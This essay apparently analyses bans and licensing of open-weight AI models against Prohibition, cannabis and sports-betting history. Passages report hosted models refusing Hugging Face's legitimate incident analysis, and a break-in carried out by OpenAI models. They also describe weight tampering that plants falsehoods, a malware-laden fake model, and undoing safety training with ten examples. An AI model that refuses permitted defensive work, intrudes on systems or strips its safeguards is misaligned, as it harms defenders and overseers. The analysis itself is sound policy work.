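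By this test, Alexander would act early against a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He would not act early against criminal hacking, because society would survive it, though it might cost billions of dollars before the government reacted. He reaches the same conclusion about biological attacks, but less confidently. He argues that AI will make biological attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an attack that kills two people with a model's help would be enough to cause a ban.

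Alexander takes most seriously the objection that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so a large attack may become possible before a small one has happened. A rough model assumes that attempted attacks occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that the dangerous improvement takes t years. The chance of no warning is then e^(−rt). With one attempt every two years and an improvement that takes a year, that chance is 61 per cent. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. At two attempts a year, the chance would fall to 14 per cent, which is still high if the next attack could cause a pandemic.

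Those rates are invented, and they favor Alexander's argument in one way, because a small attack would serve as a warning only if investigators found out that a model had helped. They would have little evidence of that if the attacker had run the model on his own computer. Alexander adds that hacking alone may alarm the public before then.

The autumn of 2026 was an early test of that prediction. The break-ins at South Korean banks began in September, and in October researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws in widely used software. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the month became known as "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He largely stands by this, but admits he is nervous and that "fine" may understate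 the disruption.

These events don't settle the argument about open weights. Disclosures rise when defenders find more flaws, so a rise can mean that defenders are using their time well. It is also unclear how much of the hacking involved open-weight models rather than closed ones. Congress had produced several bills but no ban by early December, though two months is a short time for any legislature, and American voters may not regard break-ins at Korean banks as their own first incident.

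The case for waiting is strongest for hacking, because models that people downloaded before a ban would become less useful to attackers as defenders fixed their software. It is much weaker for dangerous biological viruses, because an old model's help might stay just as useful.

Alexander's political argument is also weaker against a narrow rule. Requiring models to be tested for biological dangers before release would affect few ordinary users, so it should meet less resistance than a ban on all open weights. Like the ban, it would need China's cooperation to work.

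## Side effects of bans, and the record of licensed markets

A ban can do more harm than it prevents, even if it delays the users it targets. Bans on alcohol and drugs led to murders, bribes, poisonings and unequal punishment. Some of these harms came from the profits of illegal sales, but there is little profit in selling model weights that people can get for free. Other harms came from secrecy, and a ban on open weights might cause those too.

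### Violence and corruption

The American homicide rate rose during the 1920s and fell after repeal. Bootleggers could not sue a supplier who cheated them or ask the police to guard a warehouse, so some used force. It is unclear how many of the murders Prohibition caused, because the rate had been rising for years before 1920 and the national figures expanded during the decade to include more states, some with high homicide rates. Corruption is easier to document. By 1930 the federal government had dismissed nearly a tenth of the people it had appointed to enforce Prohibition, for bribery, extortion and other misconduct, a figure that excludes anyone who was not caught.

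People usually share open weights for free, so they have little revenue to fight over or to pay bribes with. But a release ban would make a strong model scarcer outside the company that trained it, and so more valuable to steal. If a training run costs $140 million, a thief could offer an employee $5 million for a copy and still save most of the cost. The risk of corruption would therefore be highest inside AI companies, and perhaps among the officials who decide which models may be released.

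### Bad liquor and tampered weights

During Prohibition, federal rules required makers of industrial alcohol to add poisons so that nobody would drink it. Bootleggers tried to remove the poisons and often failed. Officials made the formula more poisonous in 1927, knowing that people would still drink the alcohol. Estimated deaths run into the thousands, though the records are poor.

Jamaica ginger was a patent medicine made mostly of alcohol. To deter drinkers, regulators let shops sell it only if it contained enough bitter ginger solids. Inspectors checked by boiling off the liquid and weighing what remained. Two Boston suppliers replaced much of the ginger with an industrial chemical that left the right weight behind. The chemical damaged nerves and partly paralysed tens of thousands of people in 1930.

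One way to tamper with a model is to hide a malicious program in the download, since files in some formats run code as soon as a user opens them. In spring 2026 attackers posted a fake copy of a small OpenAI model on Hugging Face that installed malware. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that a commercial scanner has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models on the site, though a vulnerability can be accidental.

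The other way is to alter the weights. In 2023 the security company Mithril edited an open model to output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, and uploaded it under a developer's name with one letter missing. The model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. This was a demonstration, and confirmed cases of criminals harming people with secretly altered language models are scarce, perhaps because such attacks are rare or because victims don't notice them.

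All of this happened while open weights were legal, so a ban would add to an existing problem. It would add less than Prohibition did, because a careful user can check whether a file has been altered, while drinkers had no such test for a bottle. A developer can publish a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, which changes if anyone alters a single weight. A user who gets the file from a stranger can repeat the calculation and compare the two fingerprints.

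A fingerprint does not help with a model that a stranger has retrained, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. Even for an unmodified model, a matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the developer's, not that it is free of hidden flaws. Users of modified models rely more on sites that scan uploads and remove bad ones, and a hosting ban would take those sites away.

### Whom the authorities would catch

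American police arrested Black people for marijuana possession at more than three times the rate of white people in 2018, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, although both groups used the drug at similar rates. Prohibition favored the rich. The law let people drink at home any alcohol they already owned, so the rich filled their cellars before it took effect.

A ban on using open weights could repeat both patterns. People with large drives and good hardware would download models before the ban took effect. Running a model at home is nearly invisible, so investigators would mostly find banned models on the computers of people they already suspected of something else.

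The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 against economic espionage, suggests that a ban on using Chinese models might fall mostly on people of Chinese heritage if prosecutors applied it to individuals. *MIT Technology Review* found that almost 90 per cent of the initiative's defendants it could identify were of Chinese heritage. A programme aimed at China would produce a high share even without bias, but several cases against academics collapsed, and the department ended the programme partly because so many people saw it as biased. Prosecuting individuals for using Chinese models would arouse the same suspicion. A ban on releasing models leaves less room for unequal treatment because it applies to a few well-known companies.

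### What "The Open-Weight Paradox" measures

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) contains the most developed argument that restrictions would reduce oversight. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, predicts that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative would lead people to use AI secretly, make poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and push customers to providers outside Western rules. He has no data of his own, so his argument depends on what his sources measured.

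As evidence of secret use, he cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. Of these leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using prohibited public AI tools. These employees were breaking company rules, not a law, and the tools were mostly services hosted by someone else. The figure also counts organisations rather than people. If every organisation had 1,000 employees, and each employee independently had a 1 in 850 chance of breaking the rule, about 69 per cent of organisations would have at least one offender, even though almost everyone obeyed. The survey shows that some people evade such rules, but it does not measure how many stop using the tools because of them.

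Gomes measures dependence by counting cloud data centres. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such chips, against 52 in the rest of the world. These figures describe dependence that already exists while open weights are available. They support his point that many countries would have to use foreign services if they lost open models, but not that every restriction would have this effect. Gomes expects these countries to run smaller models on ordinary servers, and a ban limited to the most capable models would still allow that. Such a ban would hurt these countries later if developers make the small models by distilling large ones that they can no longer obtain.

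As evidence of migration, Gomes relies mainly on the evasion of chip controls, including by a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. But chips are a different product from models, and the case does not show how many buyers gave up. He also points to the more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, but the site grew to that size, and Chinese models gained their large share of its downloads, without a ban. If that share rose after a ban, it would be hard to tell how much of the rise the ban had caused.

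The history of offshore betting makes the direction of Gomes's predictions plausible, but the size of the effects is unknown. His claim is also more modest than his title suggests. He accepts that access limits and licensing can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may offset the gain if governments provide no alternative.

### What Hugging Face needed during the break-in

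Bans would harm defenders more directly by taking away models they use to investigate attacks. In July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to analyse a break-in by a group of OpenAI models. The intruders were active from 9 to 13 July and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hosted models refused much of the analysis, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. With GLM-5.2 running on its own machines, Hugging Face did in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

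Hugging Face also preferred a local model because it kept the stolen passwords and keys mentioned in the log on the company's systems. A hosted service would require defenders to send such data elsewhere, even if it never refused a verified defender's request. Only a model on the defender's own machines avoids that, whether its weights are public or a developer supplies them under contract.

The attackers in this case were closed models, including one that OpenAI used only internally, so restricting open weights would not have prevented the attack. An American release ban would not have affected GLM-5.2 either, because its developer is in Beijing. A ban on using Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using it and delayed the company's understanding of the attack by perhaps a few days. Nobody has counted how often defenders are in this position.

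People have drawn broader conclusions from the episode than Hugging Face did in its disclosure, where it said the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to supply them. David Sacks argued that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. But a model that answers everyone would help attackers as well as defenders.

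### American sports betting after 2018

Governments that lift a ban usually hope to replace an illegal market with a supervised one. Experience suggests that the illegal market's share often shrinks while total use rises. The largest recent example began in May 2018, when the US Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. NCAA* struck down a federal law against sports betting. Since then, 39 states and the District of Columbia have legalised sports betting.

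Goss and Mangrum (2026), in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, followed spending from more than 80 million bank and card accounts as states legalised mobile betting at different times. After legalisation, spending at the main online sportsbooks rose about tenfold, and the share of people who deposited money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points. In states where betting was still illegal, counties within 15 miles of a legal state had an increase in spending about 14 per cent as large. Betting apps check where a customer is, so some people drove across the border to bet, and the effect faded with distance until it disappeared by 60 miles.

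These figures cover 13 licensed brands. Someone who switched from a bookmaker to one of these brands would appear as a new gambler, so the tenfold increase exaggerates the rise in total betting.

Data on debt help to fill the gap. If people had merely moved their bets from illegal bookmakers to legal ones, they should not have had much more trouble paying their bills. But Goss and Mangrum found that the share of borrowers at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.7 per cent. Dividing by the 3.1 per cent of people who took up betting gives

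0.31 / 3.1 = 10 percentage points

for each new bettor, if legalisation affected nobody else's debts. This suggests that total gambling losses rose. Part of the increase may only reflect better records, because a missed card payment appears in a credit file and a debt to a bookmaker does not.

The same data give another reason to doubt the estimate for new bettors. In nearby counties without legal betting, spending on betting rose about 15 per cent as much as in legal states, but late payments rose 58 per cent as much. If betting caused the rise in late payments in both places, each dollar spent on it did almost four times as much damage in the nearby counties. Perhaps only people with serious gambling problems would drive that far to place a bet, or perhaps something else was harming borrowers in those counties.

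*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, by Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio, found larger effects from online betting. In credit records for about 7 million people, average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after states allowed any sports betting, and by about 12 points when states that already had betting shops added online betting. Goss and Mangrum found that the median score fell by only about one point. Their correction for cross-border betting should have made their estimate larger, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

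Estimates of online betting's effect on bankruptcy have fallen. A working paper by the same three researchers found that online betting raised the likelihood of bankruptcy by 25 to 30 per cent, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The later figure was 10 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *When legal sports betting surges, so do Americans' financial problems* (2026). Neither team found a significant change in bankruptcies from legal betting overall.

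*New data shows no surge in problem gambling following sports betting expansion*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, disputes that legalisation caused much harm. It argues that gamblers in Maryland had moved to legal venues and that tighter rules would send people back to illegal ones. Its claim about addiction and the credit studies could both be right, since many people can lose more than they can afford without becoming addicted.

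### Did the illegal market shrink?

The American Gaming Association, which represents the legal industry, estimates that Americans bet $84 billion illegally and $172 billion legally in the year to June 2025. The illegal share was 33 per cent, down from 40 per cent in 2022, according to Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows*. But illegal betting still grew by about $20 billion, or about a third, over those three years. The figures imply that total betting grew from roughly $160 billion to $256 billion.

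Before the *Murphy* ruling, the association had put illegal betting at about $150 billion a year. If both estimates were right, illegal betting fell by more than half by 2022 and then partly recovered, but there is little reason to trust either enough to conclude that. *‘Completely Made Up Numbers’*, on GamblingHarm.org, points out that offshore operators share no data and that the legal industry uses the estimate when it lobbies for more legal betting.

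The result also depends on what counts as licensed. Prediction markets such as Kalshi now take bets on sports under federal rather than state rules. An economist told Fortune (2026) that Americans might have staked $50 billion to $100 billion on sports there in 2025, on top of about $166 billion with state-licensed firms. If they staked $75 billion on prediction markets and illegal betting was still $84 billion, counting prediction markets as licensed raises the licensed share of the total from 51 to 74 per cent.

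The trend is clearer for online casinos. According to Clark, who describes a University of California study of more than 700,000 gamblers, betting kept rising over five years in every state that legalised them. Only 4 per cent of the gamblers in the study made money.

### Canadian cannabis and American alcohol

Canada legalised cannabis for recreational use in October 2018. At first most buyers stayed with illegal dealers, who charged less than C$6 a gram in 2019, while legal shops charged about C$10. As more shops opened and legal prices fell, licensed sellers' share of spending rose to around 70 per cent by 2023.

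In the Canadian government's annual survey, the share of people aged 16 or over who had used cannabis in the past year rose from about 22 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent in 2024. Use had been rising before legalisation, and some people may have become more willing to admit to it. The share of users who took it daily or almost daily changed little. Legalisation replaced much more of the illegal market for cannabis in Canada than it seems to have done for betting in the United States, and cannabis use rose less than betting did.

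Quebec did not allow shops to sell cannabis sweets, which young children can mistake for ordinary ones, but three other Canadian provinces did. After legalisation, the rate of hospital admissions for cannabis poisoning among children under ten about tripled in Quebec and rose more than sevenfold in those three provinces. Other differences between the provinces may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that a licensed market can avoid some harm by excluding its most dangerous product.

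Total drinking does not seem to have jumped after repeal, although legal sales rose from about one gallon of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over in 1934 to about one and a half in 1940. Some of that increase replaced bootleg alcohol, and incomes were also recovering. Most states licensed private sellers or ran their own liquor shops, and limited when and where people could buy alcohol. Illegal distilling continued for decades, particularly in dry counties, but far fewer drinkers depended on it.

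### When licensing reduces harm

Whether a licensed market is an improvement depends on how much total use grows, how much of it is licensed, and how much safer licensed use is. Suppose all use was illegal before. Let r be total use after legalisation divided by total use before, c the licensed share, and k the harm from a unit of licensed use divided by the harm from a unit of illegal use. If illegal use is as harmful as before, then

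harm after / harm before = r × [(1 − c) + c × k].

The Canadian figures imply that total cannabis use rose by about 18 per cent after legalisation (r = 1.18) and that about 70 per cent of it is licensed (c = 0.7). Total harm then falls only if legal cannabis is at least 22 per cent less harmful than illegal cannabis (k < 0.78). If betting doubled and two thirds of it was licensed, a legal bet would have to do less than a quarter of the harm of an illegal one for total harm to fall. That is a demanding standard for apps that let people bet at any hour, although legal bookmakers do not collect debts by force.

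Betting and cannabis were licensed after being banned, but publishing open weights is already legal and needs no licence, so a licensing system would restrict the market. Going by those cases, total use would probably fall, and an illegal market would appear. If licensed models were much worse or much more expensive than unlicensed ones, more users would turn to the illegal market, as Canadians did when legal cannabis was expensive.

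### Release in stages

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that the more dangerous a model might be, the more evidence of safety its developer should need before releasing it. Most models would stay fully open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was useful to science, approved researchers could download its weights, much as researchers can apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could use the model on a host's machines without getting the weights.

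This plan needs tests that measure what a model can do after someone has retrained it, and agreement on how much danger is too much, but neither exists yet. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on AI and biological weapons. Both found that current systems still required real expertise, but they differed greatly on how urgent the danger was. Without a common standard, one company can withhold a model as too risky while another publishes a similarly capable one.

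The main objection is that approved downloads leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. If 1,000 researchers each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a file each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63 per cent. Keeping the file on a host's machines avoids this, but then the host can see the researchers' work and withdraw their access. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough for open release under such a system.

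### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders a model before everyone else produced the best results under Commey's main assumptions. This works only if someone chooses the defenders in advance and they finish their repairs before the wider release. Defenders would need approval before an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, because applying during one could delay their response.

Critics usually complain that the list will favour large companies. A bank can prove its identity and employ people to use the model, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer or lawyer. The model's developer could include these volunteers by working through the organisations that already coordinate software repairs, but each addition makes a leak or a stolen account more likely. Access through a developer's servers also depends on the developer and its government, as Anthropic's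 customers learned from the export order of June 2026.

### Licences to publish

Senator Schiff's bill would create a licensing system for advanced models. Such a system needs an agency with clear criteria, enough skilled staff to judge applications quickly, and some power over foreign developers. Without that power, licensing would mainly delay American models while Chinese ones came out on schedule.

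Critics object that licences protect the largest firms, and fixed compliance costs do burden small firms more. If testing and legal advice cost $5 million, they add less than 4 per cent to the cost of a $140 million training run but double the cost of a $5 million one. Legal online sports betting in the United States is also concentrated. FanDuel and DraftKings take most of the revenue, although their advertising and early start probably matter more than the cost of licences.

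A threshold can exempt small developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if training it took more than 10^25 operations. But Gomes notes that people can make dangerous changes to a model with far less computation than any such threshold. He cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to a closed model as well as an open one, so he concludes that restricting open weights doesn't address the underlying problem. His conclusion goes too far, because the developer of a closed model can inspect the examples and cancel the account. The experiment does mean that a licence has to take account of what others could do to a model after its release.

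Licensing can also give a government an interest in the success of the industry it regulates. States that tax betting profits earn more when people lose more. Michigan Public cites a report that one online gambling company made 70 per cent of its profits from less than 1 per cent of its users. An AI regulator would not normally receive a share of developers' sales, but it might be lenient with a company that politicians regarded as a national champion.

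### Duties on hosts

Governments could instead let hosts offer open-weight models but require the hosts to scan files for malware, act on reports of dangerous models, or check customers who rent large clusters. This would work only if the law can reach the hosts and software can carry out most of the duties, since no staff could review two million models by hand.

Liability for damage is a related approach. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation even if the maker was not careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. As Gomes explains, a company that builds open weights into a paid product does not get this exemption, so it has a reason to check the weights before using them.

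Hosts may respond to heavy duties by dropping open models, which would turn the rule into a hosting ban. Large cloud companies could afford the checks more easily than small ones. Users who disliked the checks could run private copies unobserved, and, as with betting, those who left would include some of the people the authorities most wanted to watch. The duties would therefore have to be light enough that ordinary customers stayed.

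### Controls built into chips

Gomes proposes leaving weights open and putting the controls in the chips that run them. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of large training runs, block unauthorised copies of the most capable models, and lose some functions if its owner missed a regular check. Chips are harder to copy than files, and few companies make advanced ones.

The technology is at an early stage. The secure computing systems now available mostly use ordinary processors, which in one test ran a model about twelve times more slowly than AI chips. Governments could also use the controls to spy on lawful work or cut off political opponents, so Gomes wants several countries to approve any use of them, with public records and independent audits. Even if manufacturers agreed, the controls would mainly come with new chips, and people could keep running downloaded models on old ones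 for years.
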